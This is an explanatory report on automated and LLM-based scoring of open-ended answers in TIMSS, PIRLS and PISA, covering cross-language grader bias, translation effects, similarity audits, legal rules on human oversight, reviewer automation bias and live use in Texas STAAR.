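TIMSS has a single rubric for each open-ended question, but every country scores its own students' answers. Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, describe how country representatives attend two international meetings to learn to apply the rubrics. They then translate the rubrics and train raters at home, so two countries that share a language can end up with slightly different instructions.

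Each country has two raters independently score about 200 answers to every question. This check can't detect a mistake that both raters learned from the same trainer. Raters can also agree because they discussed their scores, which the rules forbid. This may have happened in one country in TIMSS 2019, where the raters agreed perfectly on every open-ended question in grade 4.

PIRLS also checks how often raters from different countries agree by having them score a common set of 200 English answers to selected questions. Only raters who read English well can take part, so the check doesn't show how the others apply the translated rubric. It also misses problems that never arise in English answers, such as an outdated word for a scientific term or a wrong Chinese character that sounds like the right one. Both have caused disagreements in TIMSS.

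### How a grader can create a gap between countries

Suppose 60% of the answers to a question are correct in each of two countries. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct ones more often in one language than in the other.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
| Share of correct answers that the grader rejects | 2% | 8% |
| Reported rate of correct answers | 58.8% | 55.2% |

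The survey would report a gap of 3.6 percentage points between languages A and B that does not exist. This error is hard to detect from the usual accuracy figures, since the grader scores 98.8% of answers correctly in language A and 95.2% in language B. The average in language B is 4.8 percentage points too low, or about 0.10 standard deviations, which is within the limit of 0.15 in the 2012 acceptance rules. On a question that 60% of students answer correctly, that limit allows a shift of about seven percentage points.

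Adding a fixed number of points for each language would not solve the problem, because the loss depends on how many answers are correct. If the grader rejects 8% of correct answers, a country with 90% correct answers loses 7.2 percentage points, while a country with 20% loses 1.6.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the reported rate. If the grader also accepted 12% of the wrong answers in language B, the reported rate would match the true rate of 60%, although almost one answer in ten would have the wrong score. But if students improved and the true rate rose to 80%, the reported rate would rise only to 76%.

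### Translating first or scoring the original

In 2018, PISA's software scored some text answers by finding earlier answers with exactly the same wording and reusing their verified scores. According to *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024), this covered about 25% of text answers across all countries and languages, and people scored the rest. Exact matching requires no translation or interpretation and works in any language, but it can't score an answer that nobody has given before.

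For other answers, researchers can translate everything into English and use one English grader, or they can use a multilingual model. Translation lets them pool the human scores from all countries to train the grader, which helps with languages that few students use. But translation can change an answer. *Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Linguistic-Integrated Reliability Audit* (Bezirhan, Jung and von Davier, 2026) points out that translation software is designed to produce fluent text, so it may tidy up fragments, unusual spellings and mixtures of languages. Translations also tend to be worse for languages with little digital text or complex word forms.

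Translation can give some students an advantage by correcting their spelling. A misspelled Korean answer may reach the grader as correct English, but an answer written in English keeps its mistakes. For this reason, the researchers in the TIMSS experiments ran an additional spelling correction on the English answers.

Scoring essays in their original language avoids translation errors, but the model may still understand some languages better than others. The Estonian trial showed that LLMs can score essays in a small language, but it did not show that they apply the same standard as in English. Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese and English rubrics and found that a prompt that gives stable results in one language may not do so in another.

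### Early experiments with PISA and TIMSS

The 2023 OECD working paper *AI scoring for international large-scale assessments using a deep learning model* tested direct scoring. It used a model that had already learned from text in many languages and trained it on old PISA answers in reading and science. The distribution of the machine's scores closely matched that of the human scores, and all but a few questions had similar statistical properties under both. The distributions can match even when individual scores are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

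*Automated Scoring in International Large-Scale Assessments* (Jung, 2024) describes an experiment that translated answers into English before scoring them. The answers were to six short science questions from TIMSS 2019 and came from eight countries, in six languages. Google Translate and ChatGPT each translated the answers, and a neural network scored each translation based on the words it contained, ignoring their order. Overall, the network's scores were close to the human scores, especially with ChatGPT's translations.

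Spelling rules can make a large difference to scores. One question asked students to name rust (生銹 in traditional Chinese). In one country, the human rater accepted several wrong characters that sound the same as or similar to the second character, but the machine rejected them. These answers accounted for 44% of the disagreements, and the rate of correct answers was 16 percentage points lower with machine scoring. The rubric has to specify whether such spellings count in each writing system.

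The grader also failed to recognise some uncommon correct answers. Students could describe a sieve as a colander, a strainer or a bucket with holes, but the network could recognise only words that appeared often enough in its training answers. An LLM is less likely to have this problem, because it has learned synonyms from general text.

### TIMSS 2023 in 42 languages

Jung, Tyack and von Davier (2025), in *Towards the implementation of automated scoring in international large-scale assessments*, extended the method to all countries in TIMSS 2023. They used about 117,500 answers in 42 languages to three short science questions. For each question, they trained a network on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. They also had ChatGPT translate the answers and score them using the rubric but no human scores.

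| Method | Answers without a usable translation | Same score as the human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate and a trained network | 2.6% | 93.0% |
| ChatGPT and a trained network | 1.4% | 90.8% |
| The better translator for each language and a trained network | 0.8% | 93.9% |
| ChatGPT for both translation and scoring | 1.5% | 91.0% |

Combining the translators worked best because they failed on different answers. Google Translate turned a misspelled Turkish answer meaning "force of gravity" into "Cuvet review", while ChatGPT translated it correctly. Google Translate succeeded with an Armenian answer that ChatGPT failed to translate.

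Depending on the question, the best method agreed with the human score on 92.5% to 94.9% of answers, whereas two raters from the same country agreed on 97.5% to 98.5% on average. The method therefore disagreed with a rater about three times as often as a second rater did, so the researchers are generous in calling it comparable to human scoring. However, raters in the same country may agree partly because they share mistakes. The test also left out answers without a usable translation, which a live survey would still have to score.

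Across all countries, the machine's average score was almost identical to the human average, but there were large differences in some countries. On the first question, the two averages differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations in eight of 52 countries. With about 155 answers per country in the test and the usual rate of disagreement, such a large difference would rarely occur by chance.

### Deciding whether the rater or the machine was wrong

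In the country with the largest discrepancy, the machine and the human rater gave different scores to 55 of 120 answers to the first question. The country's own check had revealed no problem, since its two raters agreed on 96.5% of answers. A native speaker found that raters had rejected outdated terms and indirect explanations that the machine accepted. Jung concludes that the human scoring was too strict. But such answers made up only 12 of the 55 disagreements, so they explain only part of the discrepancy.

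Comparing countries that share a language gave clearer evidence. Scorers in one of three Chinese-speaking countries tended to reject a synonym that scorers in the other two accepted. That synonym accounted for 18 of the country's 22 disagreements with the machine. Scorers in one of five Russian-speaking countries rejected a misspelled answer that was accepted in the other four. The PIRLS check could not have revealed either difference because its answers were in English.

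In other countries, most disagreements arose because ChatGPT sometimes invented a correct answer when it could not read what the student had written, and the grader then gave the student credit. This caused 12 of 15 disagreements in one country and all ten in another. The researchers had included the question in the translation prompt to help with unclear answers, which may also have made it easier for ChatGPT to guess a correct answer. A survey could reduce this risk by having a second model check each translation against the original without seeing the question.

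High agreement can be misleading too. In one country, the machine matched 95.6% of the human scores on the third question, yet kappa was −0.01, no better than chance. Almost all the answers were wrong, so a machine that marked every answer wrong would also have agreed with the raters nearly every time. The 95.6% is therefore very weak evidence that the machine can recognise a correct answer in that language.

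The ChatGPT model in this study dates from early 2024, and current models are much better at translation. Research has also moved toward scoring answers in their original language. Bezirhan and colleagues cite a 2026 study that did this, and add that translation is still often used for consistency checks and human review. Survey organizers can compare the two approaches by using both to score answers that humans have already scored, separately for each language.

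### Checking scores against similar answers

Checks by second raters cover only a small sample of answers. *Reconceptualizing Scoring Reliability Through Linguistic Similarity* (2026) proposes an audit that uses every answer and needs no extra human scores. It assumes that answers with nearly the same meaning should receive the same score. The audit has four steps:

1. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, even if their wording differs.
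2. For each answer, the software finds the three other answers with the most similar embeddings. It measures similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
3. The software adds up the similarities of the neighbours that received each score. The score with the highest total becomes the benchmark if it has more than 60% of the combined weight.
4. The software compares the benchmark with the answer's human score. The final figure is the share of answers where the two match, with more weight for answers whose neighbours are very similar.

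Suppose a rater rejected an answer whose three neighbours have similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90. Raters accepted the first two and rejected the third. The two accepted neighbours make up 1.88 of the total weight of 2.78, or 68%, so the benchmark is "correct". Because this differs from the rater's decision, the audit flags the answer for an expert to check.

In 2025, the developers tried the audit on two PIRLS questions, each with more than 14,000 answers from the countries that took the 2021 test on computers. GPT-4o first translated the answers into English. The audit produced agreement figures of 0.881 and 0.755, compared with 0.868 and 0.768 in the human check with English answers.

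The figures are close, but two questions are too few to show that the audit can replace the human check. The two methods also measure different things. The human check has different raters score the same answers, while the audit compares the scores of different answers.

The result also depends on the settings, which the developers chose by trying 28 combinations on the same answers. Raising the threshold from 60% to 70% lowered the figure for the second question from 0.755 to 0.509. With three neighbours of similar weight, two matching scores have about 67% of the total weight, so all three must match to reach 70%. At the 70% threshold, about 41% of the answers to that question had no benchmark.

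### Auditing without translation

In July 2026, Bezirhan and colleagues tested whether the audit needs translation. They used more than 160,000 answers in 29 languages to 11 right-or-wrong questions from PIRLS 2021. They ran the audit twice with each of three embedding models, once on English translations by GPT-4.1 and once on the original answers.

Leaving out the translation lowered average agreement by only 0.003 to 0.009, depending on the model. The largest change on any question was 0.014. The audit could also include 384 answers that GPT-4.1 had failed to translate, and adding them hardly changed the results. Translation is therefore unnecessary for estimating how consistent the scores are overall.

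The choice of version matters more when the aim is to find individual scoring mistakes. With the embedding model Qwen3, the benchmark differed from about 5% of the human scores in either version, but the two versions also gave different benchmarks to about 5% of answers. When the benchmarks differ on a right-or-wrong question, only one of them can differ from the human score, so the answer is flagged as suspicious in only one version. An expert who reviewed the answers flagged in one version would therefore miss about half of those flagged in the other.

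The researchers report their results by question rather than by language. A language with 1% of the answers could have much less reliable benchmarks without visibly changing the average.

The audit's main weakness is that it can't detect scoring errors that similar answers share. If a country's raters reject every answer with an outdated word for gravity, and the three nearest neighbours all contain that word, the human score matches the benchmark, so the audit misses the error. This could happen more often without translation if the embedding model places answers in the same language close together, because the neighbours would tend to come from the same country. A survey could reduce the risk by choosing neighbours only from other countries, but it would still miss a mistake that raters everywhere make.

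For the same reason, the audit is poor evidence that an LLM grader is accurate. A grader that wrongly rejects a word every time is consistent, so it could do very well in the audit. The survey still needs human scores in each language to find such errors.

### A minimum check for a new language

The Center for Assessment (2026), an American nonprofit, sets three conditions for using a scoring system in live tests. The system must give the same answer the same score every time, its developers must have validated it against human ratings, and it must run in a secure, locally controlled environment. If a survey translates answers before scoring them, the first condition also applies to the translator, because a new translation can change the score even if the grader stays the same.

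For each new language, a survey should validate the grader on real student answers in that language. At a minimum, it can take these steps:

- **Measure both kinds of error.** At least two trained raters score a sample of answers to each question. The survey then calculates how often the grader rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and compares both rates with those in other languages.
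- **Review the disagreements.** A native speaker who knows the rubric decides whether the rater or the machine was wrong. If another country uses the same language, its raters should score some of the answers too.
- **Keep difficult answers in the sample.** These include misspellings, dialect words and answers that the translator can't handle. The survey must also decide in advance how to score them.
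- **Compare with the multiple-choice results.** If students in one country do much worse on a machine-scored question than their multiple-choice results would suggest, the grader is one possible cause. The curriculum and the translation of the question are others.

A survey needs about 200 correct answers in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rejection rates of 2% and 8%. If 60% of answers are correct, it needs about 340 answers per question. The 200 answers that TIMSS already double-scores in each country would include only 120 correct ones, which would lower the chance of detection to about 57%. In a country where a tenth of students answer correctly, the survey would need about 2,000 answers.

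Having two raters score 340 answers in each of 42 languages would take about 28,600 human scores for a single question. Combining several questions would reduce the work but could hide a problem with one keyword. In TIMSS 2023, for example, one translator struggled with one important word in several languages. As long as people still score every answer, a survey can use their scores and pay only for reviewing disagreements.

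A cheaper preliminary test is to have professional translators put the same 50 answers into every language. Because the content is the same, the scores should be too. This test can rule out a bad grader, but passing it doesn't show that a grader is good enough, because professional translations don't contain children's spelling mistakes.

If the automated grader fails in one language, people can score the responses in that language instead. The survey team then has to check that the human scoring standard matches the automated one used for other languages, or the switch may create a new gap between countries.

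### What is known about PIRLS 2026

PIRLS 2026 is the first round in which all students take the test on computers, and 58 education systems are due to take part. *PIRLS 2026 Assessment Frameworks* (von Davier and Kennedy, 2024) lists automated scoring among the round's innovations but does not specify which questions it will cover. In TIMSS 2023, people scored the more complex written answers, while AI mainly checked the consistency of their scores. Bookbinder and colleagues expected AI to play a larger role in later rounds.

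IEA Insider (2025), the association's magazine, still described AI in TIMSS and PIRLS as in a research phase and said it would mean "augmentation, not replacement" of human expertise. In the same issue, von Davier (2025) wrote about refining automated scoring for operational use in the next rounds. According to IEA's *PIRLS 2026* timeline, southern hemisphere countries finish collecting answers in December 2026, and the results will appear in December 2027.

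If a machine scores any of the written answers, PIRLS will also have to make sure that a change in scores since 2021 reflects students' reading and not the new grader. It could have the machine rescore the 2021 answers, but only about half of the countries took that test on computers. For the others, someone would first have to transcribe the children's handwritten answers without correcting their mistakes.

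## Deciding where people stay in the process

An automated grader will give some students the wrong score even if it passes every validation test. People can correct some of these errors, but paying them is the largest cost of scoring. An exam board therefore has to decide which answers people should read, and whether they should see the machine's score before they judge. Exam regulations and data-protection law limit these choices.

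### What the rules require

Ofqual bans AI as the sole marker of regulated qualifications in England because it defines an assessor as a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Software cannot meet that definition, according to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the English awarding body Gateway Qualifications. The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

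It is less clear how much human involvement would be enough. In the Ofqual working paper, Williamson rules out AI as a "sole or primary marker" in one passage, but only as the sole means of determining a mark in another. Only the second wording might allow a board to have a machine score every answer while people check a sample. She also leaves open whether it counts as human review when experts monitor the statistics of the machine's scores without reading any answers.

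Ofqual's blog post *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for checking human marking and training new markers. It also treats the right to challenge a mark as a basic principle, and warns that this right is harder to uphold when nobody can reliably explain the mark. An exam board therefore needs people who can hear appeals, whatever else it automates.

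The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, among other duties. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which may make it easier for a board to compare groups of students.

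Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require a person to mark every script, and it requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database. A board in Estonia or Ireland could therefore use a machine as the main grader, as long as trained people have the authority to change its scores.

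Some uses may be exempt from these duties. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that not all AI systems in education are high-risk. Article 6 exempts, for example, a system that detects departures from earlier human decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review. A system that only flags unusual human marks might therefore qualify, but one that supplies the score would not. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

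Data-protection law also limits fully automated grading. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Failing a school-leaving exam probably has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. A ministry that wants fully automated scoring would probably need such a law, because students can hardly consent freely when the exam is compulsory.

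Having someone click "approve" on every score does not exempt an exam board from Article 22 of the GDPR, because European data-protection authorities consider human involvement meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence and authority to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a machine's exam score could count as one if a university relies on it heavily. Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so Ofqual's requirement is now the stricter limit in England.

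### What each arrangement can catch

The table compares five arrangements by how many human scores they need and which machine errors people can correct. The review shares in the last two rows are examples.

| Arrangement | Human scores per 100 answers | Machine errors that people can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person scores, a machine checks | 100, plus flagged answers | All, because the machine does not set the score | Costs more than a single human rater |
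| A machine scores, a person sees the score and can change it | 100 | All in principle | The reviewer may follow the machine |
| Both score independently and the board averages | 100, plus large disagreements | Half of each error, or more after a third reading | Half of any machine bias remains |
| A machine scores, people score doubtful answers | 20 | Those that look doubtful | Confident errors pass |
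| A machine scores, people score a random sample | 10 | About a tenth | Measures errors more than it corrects them |

A random sample is still important for estimating how often the machine is wrong. If people score 2,000 randomly chosen answers and find that the machine misgraded 10% of them, the true error rate is probably within 1.3 percentage points of that. Reviews of doubtful answers cannot provide this estimate because they select answers the machine is more likely to have misgraded.

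Williamson asks what a board should do when a sample check finds a bad mark. If experts can explain the mistake, they can rescore the affected answers. If they cannot, the board may have to rescore everything, which requires enough trained raters at short notice. A board should decide before the exam what error rate would trigger a rescore and who would do it.

People and machines can also score different parts of the rubric. For example, a machine can score punctuation while a person scores the argument. The board then has to make sure the two scores don't reward the same quality twice. When a machine checks human marking, a large difference between the two marks can also lead to retraining for the rater instead of a second mark for the student.

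Universities have less formal systems than exam boards, but some have added external checks. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* require staff to send samples of AI-supported marking to external examiners if the marks count towards a degree. In all these arrangements, the board or university must state who is responsible for the final mark. English awarding body NCFE's guidance, *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, leaves that responsibility with the assessor even when AI has helped.

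### Averaging human and machine scores

Suppose a human rater's random errors are typically three points and a machine's are four. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the two scores has a typical error of √(3² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 2.5 points, which is smaller than the rater's alone. If the machine's typical error is six points, the average has a typical error of 3.4 points, and the board would do better to use the rater's score alone. With equal weights, averaging helps only if the machine's typical error is less than about 1.7 (√3) times the rater's.

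*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* tested combinations of this kind on writing tasks from AP Chinese, an American exam that can earn students university credit. Two trained raters and seven LLMs scored 120 texts by 30 college students, who each told two stories from pictures and answered two emails. The researchers estimated how consistently different numbers of people and LLMs would rank the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimate was 0.81 for two human raters and 0.71 for two LLMs.

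One person and two LLMs ranked the students more reliably than three LLMs on both the stories and the emails. On the emails, however, they were less reliable than one person and one LLM. The calculation gave every score the same weight, so adding the second LLM reduced the human share of the result from a half to a third. A board that wants to use several LLMs can keep the human share at a half by averaging the LLM scores first, then averaging the result with the human score.

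The study supports keeping a person involved in grading, but it can't show how much a board would gain from this today. It included only 30 students, and its LLMs, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long outdated. It also treated the LLMs as interchangeable, so the 0.71 reflects disagreement between models, which wouldn't arise for a board using only one. The measure concerns only how students are ranked, so it would not reveal that an LLM scores everyone too low.

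### Sending doubtful answers to people

In routing, a machine scores most answers and people score selected ones. Suppose a machine scores 100,000 answers and gets 10,000 wrong. The board can afford human review of 20% of the answers, a share between those of Massachusetts and Texas, and reviewers correct 90% of the errors they see.

| How the board picks the 20,000 answers | Errors reached | Errors corrected | Errors left |
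|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 1,800 | 8,200 |
| Routing that captures 60% of errors | 6,000 | 5,400 | 4,600 |
| Routing that captures every error | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The board would have to review a random sample of 60,000 answers to catch as many errors as routing does when it sends 60% of them to reviewers. Reviewers never see most of the remaining 4,600 errors, so perfect reviewing would remove only another 600. Sending 80% of the errors to reviewers instead of 60% would remove another 1,800. Reviewers can also introduce errors. Of the answers they receive, 14,000 already have the right score, and wrongly changing 2% of these would add 280 errors.

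Routing works especially well on short answers, because many students write the same thing. *Down the Cascades of Omethi* (Zehner, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for PISA that passes each answer through a series of methods. The first methods tidy up the text and look for a known answer with the same wording, which is very accurate but can't handle new wording. Answers without a match go on to more flexible but less accurate methods, including fine-tuned language models. The process stops as soon as one method assigns a score, and people score the answers that no method could.

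On 3.8 million PISA answers in eleven languages, this reduced human scoring by 71% on average. Overall agreement with the reference scores was very high, with a kappa of 0.957. That figure includes the answers that people scored, so it describes the results that would go into the survey, assuming the human scores are right. For the answers the system scored itself, kappa was 0.804, and a board judging the system should use this figure.

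The reduction in human scoring varies with the method and the questions. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* reports a 26.1% reduction for a digital reading test, with large differences between questions. In *Semi-automatic coding*, Andersen, Zehner and Goldhammer (2022) used software to group similar answers, and a person scored some from each group. Once the software estimated that a group was sufficiently likely to be uniform, it gave the rest of the group the same score. In a simulation, this cut human work by 52%, and about 3% of scores were wrong. None of these methods would reduce human scoring much for essays, because no two students write the same one.

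### Whether doubt tracks error

In the 100,000-answer example, the advantage of routing depends entirely on the assumption that 60% of the errors are among the fifth of answers flagged as doubtful. If the flags were unrelated to the errors, that fifth would contain only 20% of them, the same as a random sample.

The simplest measure of doubt is the confidence an LLM reports, but Rubin and Grissom found it of little use, as did the study of three British universities. Williamson warns more generally that the confidence measures of current AI systems may not match their real accuracy.

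*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) proposes having several models score each answer and using the average as the mark, with a person marking only the answers on which the models disagree most. Measuring disagreement costs nothing extra if the exam board already pays for several models. When a question has a single correct answer, disagreement also shows that at least one model is wrong.

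But models can share an error, as the three in the university study often did. If every answer is equally hard to score and the errors follow a bell curve with the same correlation between all models, the spread of the scores contains no information about the error of their average. Disagreement is useful only if some answers are harder to score than others, and the models both disagree more and make larger errors on them. The physics study also found that models anchored on the reference material they received, so models given the same flawed mark scheme may all make the same mistake without disagreeing.

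Sending answers to a person only when the automated grader is uncertain also creates a fairness problem. If the grader takes a point off for non-native phrasing every time, its scores show no uncertainty, so the system would not send those answers to a person.

Another option is to have an LLM look for inconsistent scores. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) propose a second round in which an LLM compares small random groups of scored answers. The LLM flags similar answers with different scores, scores that do not fit the rubric, and cases of low confidence. The instructor then reviews the flagged answers, starting with the most serious, and approves the final grades.

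An experiment published in July 2026 tested only the first round of scoring. Six LLM set-ups from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded 28 students' answers to seven open-ended questions on a university discrete mathematics exam. The first prompt required complete justifications and made the grading too harsh, so the researchers added a second that gave more credit for partly correct reasoning, which brought every model's scores closer to the human ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points, while the human totals spanned about 30 points. But the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so the scores ranked the students less accurately even though they were closer to the human ones.

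The best set-ups matched the human score exactly on only 22% of the answers. An instructor who wanted to correct every difference would have to review almost four out of five answers, so routing would save very little. Exact agreement is a strict standard when a question is worth many points, and a single set of human scores also contains errors. Still, routing makes sense only if the machine is right most of the time.

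A board can also choose which exams people rescore by how close the machine's totals are to a grade boundary, which does not require a confidence estimate from the machine. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent graded the handwritten university exams of 20 students. Its totals correlated at 0.97 with the human totals but averaged 0.68 marks higher. The study concludes that the system can assist instructors but not replace them for students near a boundary. Its statistics imply that most machine totals were between 0.7 marks below and 2.1 marks above the human total. People would therefore need to rescore exams that the machine placed up to about two marks above a boundary or less than one mark below it. These limits are rough because they come from only 20 exams, and the method would miss a rare large error if the machine's total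 was far from a boundary.

A board can test any of these signals by sorting its anchor answers from most to least doubtful and calculating what share of the errors fall in the top fifth. A precise estimate takes many answers. If 10% of 300 anchor answers have errors, the share is based on only 30 errors, so an estimate of 60% would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

### What happens when raters see the machine's score

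The example also assumes that reviewers correct 90% of the errors in the scores they review. That may be optimistic if they see the machine's score first, because it may pull their own estimates toward it (anchoring) or they may rely too heavily on the machine (automation bias).

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had more than 1,300 teachers in Greece review the same student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers chose at random whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether the label attributed it to a person or to AI. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the harsh version gave a five to work that deserved an eight. The teachers could change the score.

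When the score was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as AI rather than human, according to the abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Human review may therefore be less effective at protecting students from harsh AI grading than from lenient AI grading.

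The experiment compared scores labelled as coming from AI with scores labelled as coming from a colleague, so it shows how much more teachers deferred to AI, but not how much seeing any score influences a reviewer. The researchers attribute over half of the extra deference to teachers' belief that the AI was capable and responsible. But they asked about these beliefs after the teachers had chosen a mark, and Silicon Canals points out that teachers may have praised the AI to justify a score they had just accepted.

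Experts can also rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving radiologists AI predictions about their cases did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that a hospital should usually assign a case either to a person or to AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. For an exam board, that would mean having people score some answers without AI assistance.

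Accepting an LLM's grade is a mistake only when the LLM is less accurate than the reviewer. Habibullah and colleagues tested LLM grading on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, with each student's exam graded by two people. The best LLM set-up had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 points. If the researchers measured the LLM's error against the average of the two graders, a third person as accurate as those graders would have been off by about 2.3 points. The LLM therefore seems to have been more accurate than one human grader, though choosing the best of 171 set-ups may overstate its accuracy. A reviewer who often overruled it could have made the grades worse.

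Warnings may help reviewers notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment outside education, 93% of warned participants later reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that errors exist is easier than correctly identifying them. Megalokonomou argues in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that training has to show them how and when their judgement is likely to fail. A trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, has been registered to test whether added context and explanations help teachers tell good AI grades from bad ones.

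### Blind review and its price

The most direct remedy is to hide the machine's score until the reviewer has recorded their own. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends this to reduce anchoring and automation bias. The reviewer also should not know why an answer was selected, since a flag suggests that the machine's score is wrong. A board can hide the reason by mixing in answers that were not flagged.

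Hiding the score from reviewers could substantially reduce errors. If seeing it lowered the share of errors they correct from 90% to 70%, routing would leave 5,800 errors instead of 4,600.

Blind reviewers have to score each answer from scratch. At Croatia's rate of €4.07 per essay, 20,000 blind reviews would cost about €81,400. The board also needs a rule for what happens when the human and machine scores differ. If the human score replaces the machine's, the result depends on a single rater. Having another person settle 7,000 disagreements would add about €28,500. The total would still be much less than the €407,000 needed for one human score on each of the 100,000 answers.

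One compromise is to show reviewers the machine's score after they have given their own, and let them revise theirs. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) used this order in an experiment with ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones. They scored 50 English essays alone, then saw the system's score, confidence and explanation. The system stored both of each teacher's scores, so researchers could see who changed their mind and whether the change was an improvement, and an exam board could do the same.

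If a board shows reviewers the machine's scores, it can mix in answers with deliberately wrong scores and measure how often reviewers correct the errors. English boards already check examiners in a similar way, using planted answers called seeds. About 140 planted errors would be enough to estimate a correction rate of 90% to within five percentage points.

### What teachers lose when they stop marking

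Many examiners are practising teachers, and marking gives them a better sense of what distinguishes a good answer from a mediocre one, which they take back to their schools. Williamson warns that this knowledge could fade if machines replace most examiners. The exam would also become more vulnerable, because if the automated grader fails during marking, the board needs people who can take over at once.

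In Estonia's 2024 exam, two people scored each essay and some essays got a third review, for a total of about 16,000 human scores. If an LLM graded the essays, and people only double-scored 300 anchor answers and audited 10% of the essays, they would give about 1,370 scores. At 100 essays per rater, the exam would need 14 raters instead of 160.

Boards could train teachers in marking as professional development instead. Williamson doubts that this would last, because training that no longer produces exam results is easy to postpone or cut. A board could also spread the remaining work over more people. If all 160 Estonian raters shared the 1,370 scores, each would score eight or nine essays a year. That would keep many teachers applying the standard, but the board would have to train 160 people to do very little scoring, which may not give them enough practice.

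Examiners also help decide what counts as good work. A history exam today may reward arguments that few teachers would have recognised twenty years ago, and examiners bring such changes into the marking. An LLM grader trained on old scores keeps applying the standards behind those scores. Updating the rubric can correct this, but only if enough people still read students' answers to notice that the rubric is out of date.

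These losses are plausible, but Williamson presents them as risks to monitor, not as measured effects. They also differ between classrooms and national exams. A teacher who hands over classroom marking can lose both practice in judging work and knowledge of their own students. Examiners mark anonymous answers, so they lose only the practice when marking is automated.

Copeland (2026) argues in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that feedback is one of the main ways university students benefit from an instructor's expertise, and that they lose this benefit if the instructor hardly looks at what the AI has written. He adds that students often distrust AI grading, a concern that staff and students in the Cambridge study shared. But he also acknowledges that the workload tempts instructors to use AI. Marking 50 essays of 1,500 words, with 200 words of feedback on each,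 means reading or writing 85,000 words for a single assignment.

Supporters of automated grading usually say that teachers can spend the time they save on teaching. In two reported cases, teachers who used AI kept reading their students' work. Chad Hemmelgarn, a high school English teacher in Ohio, told Education Week (2025) that he has AI catch grammar and spelling mistakes in early drafts so that he has time for "more intense, personalized feedback". *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a classroom pilot in which teachers valued the AI's comments more than its scores. They did not treat its output as final, and they had to step in when a comment and a grade did not match.

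The argument that automated grading frees teachers to teach is weaker for national exams. Irish examiners are paid separately for 26 days of full-time marking, so automation would not by itself give their students extra lessons. Examiners would lose income, the exam authority would keep the savings, and teaching would benefit only if the authority or the ministry spent that money on it. The argument is stronger for coursework that teachers mark as part of their normal job. Williamson mentions the time saved there as a possible benefit, but teachers would also lose the most detailed view of what each student can do.

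## What has happened in live testing programmes

In most of the trials described so far, machine scores did not affect students' results. A few testing programmes do use machine scores in results, and their records show how errors are found and who corrects them. These records are weaker evidence about LLMs, because Texas and the English test PTE Academic use engines trained on human scores, and a prompted LLM could make quite different mistakes.

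### How Texas divides the work

Since the 2022–23 school year, Texas law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points on STAAR, the state's school tests. In 2024, students wrote about 15.8 million open-ended answers, which the state had to score and report within 21 days (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, Fifteenth Court of Appeals, 2025). The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, because an automated engine had taken over most of the scoring in December 2023.

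The Texas education agency says that scoring every answer by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). If the engine alone scores three quarters of the answers, that is roughly $1.30 to $1.70 for each answer that no person scores. The agency is estimating what it would cost to score the new test entirely by hand, so the figure does not show a fall in actual spending.

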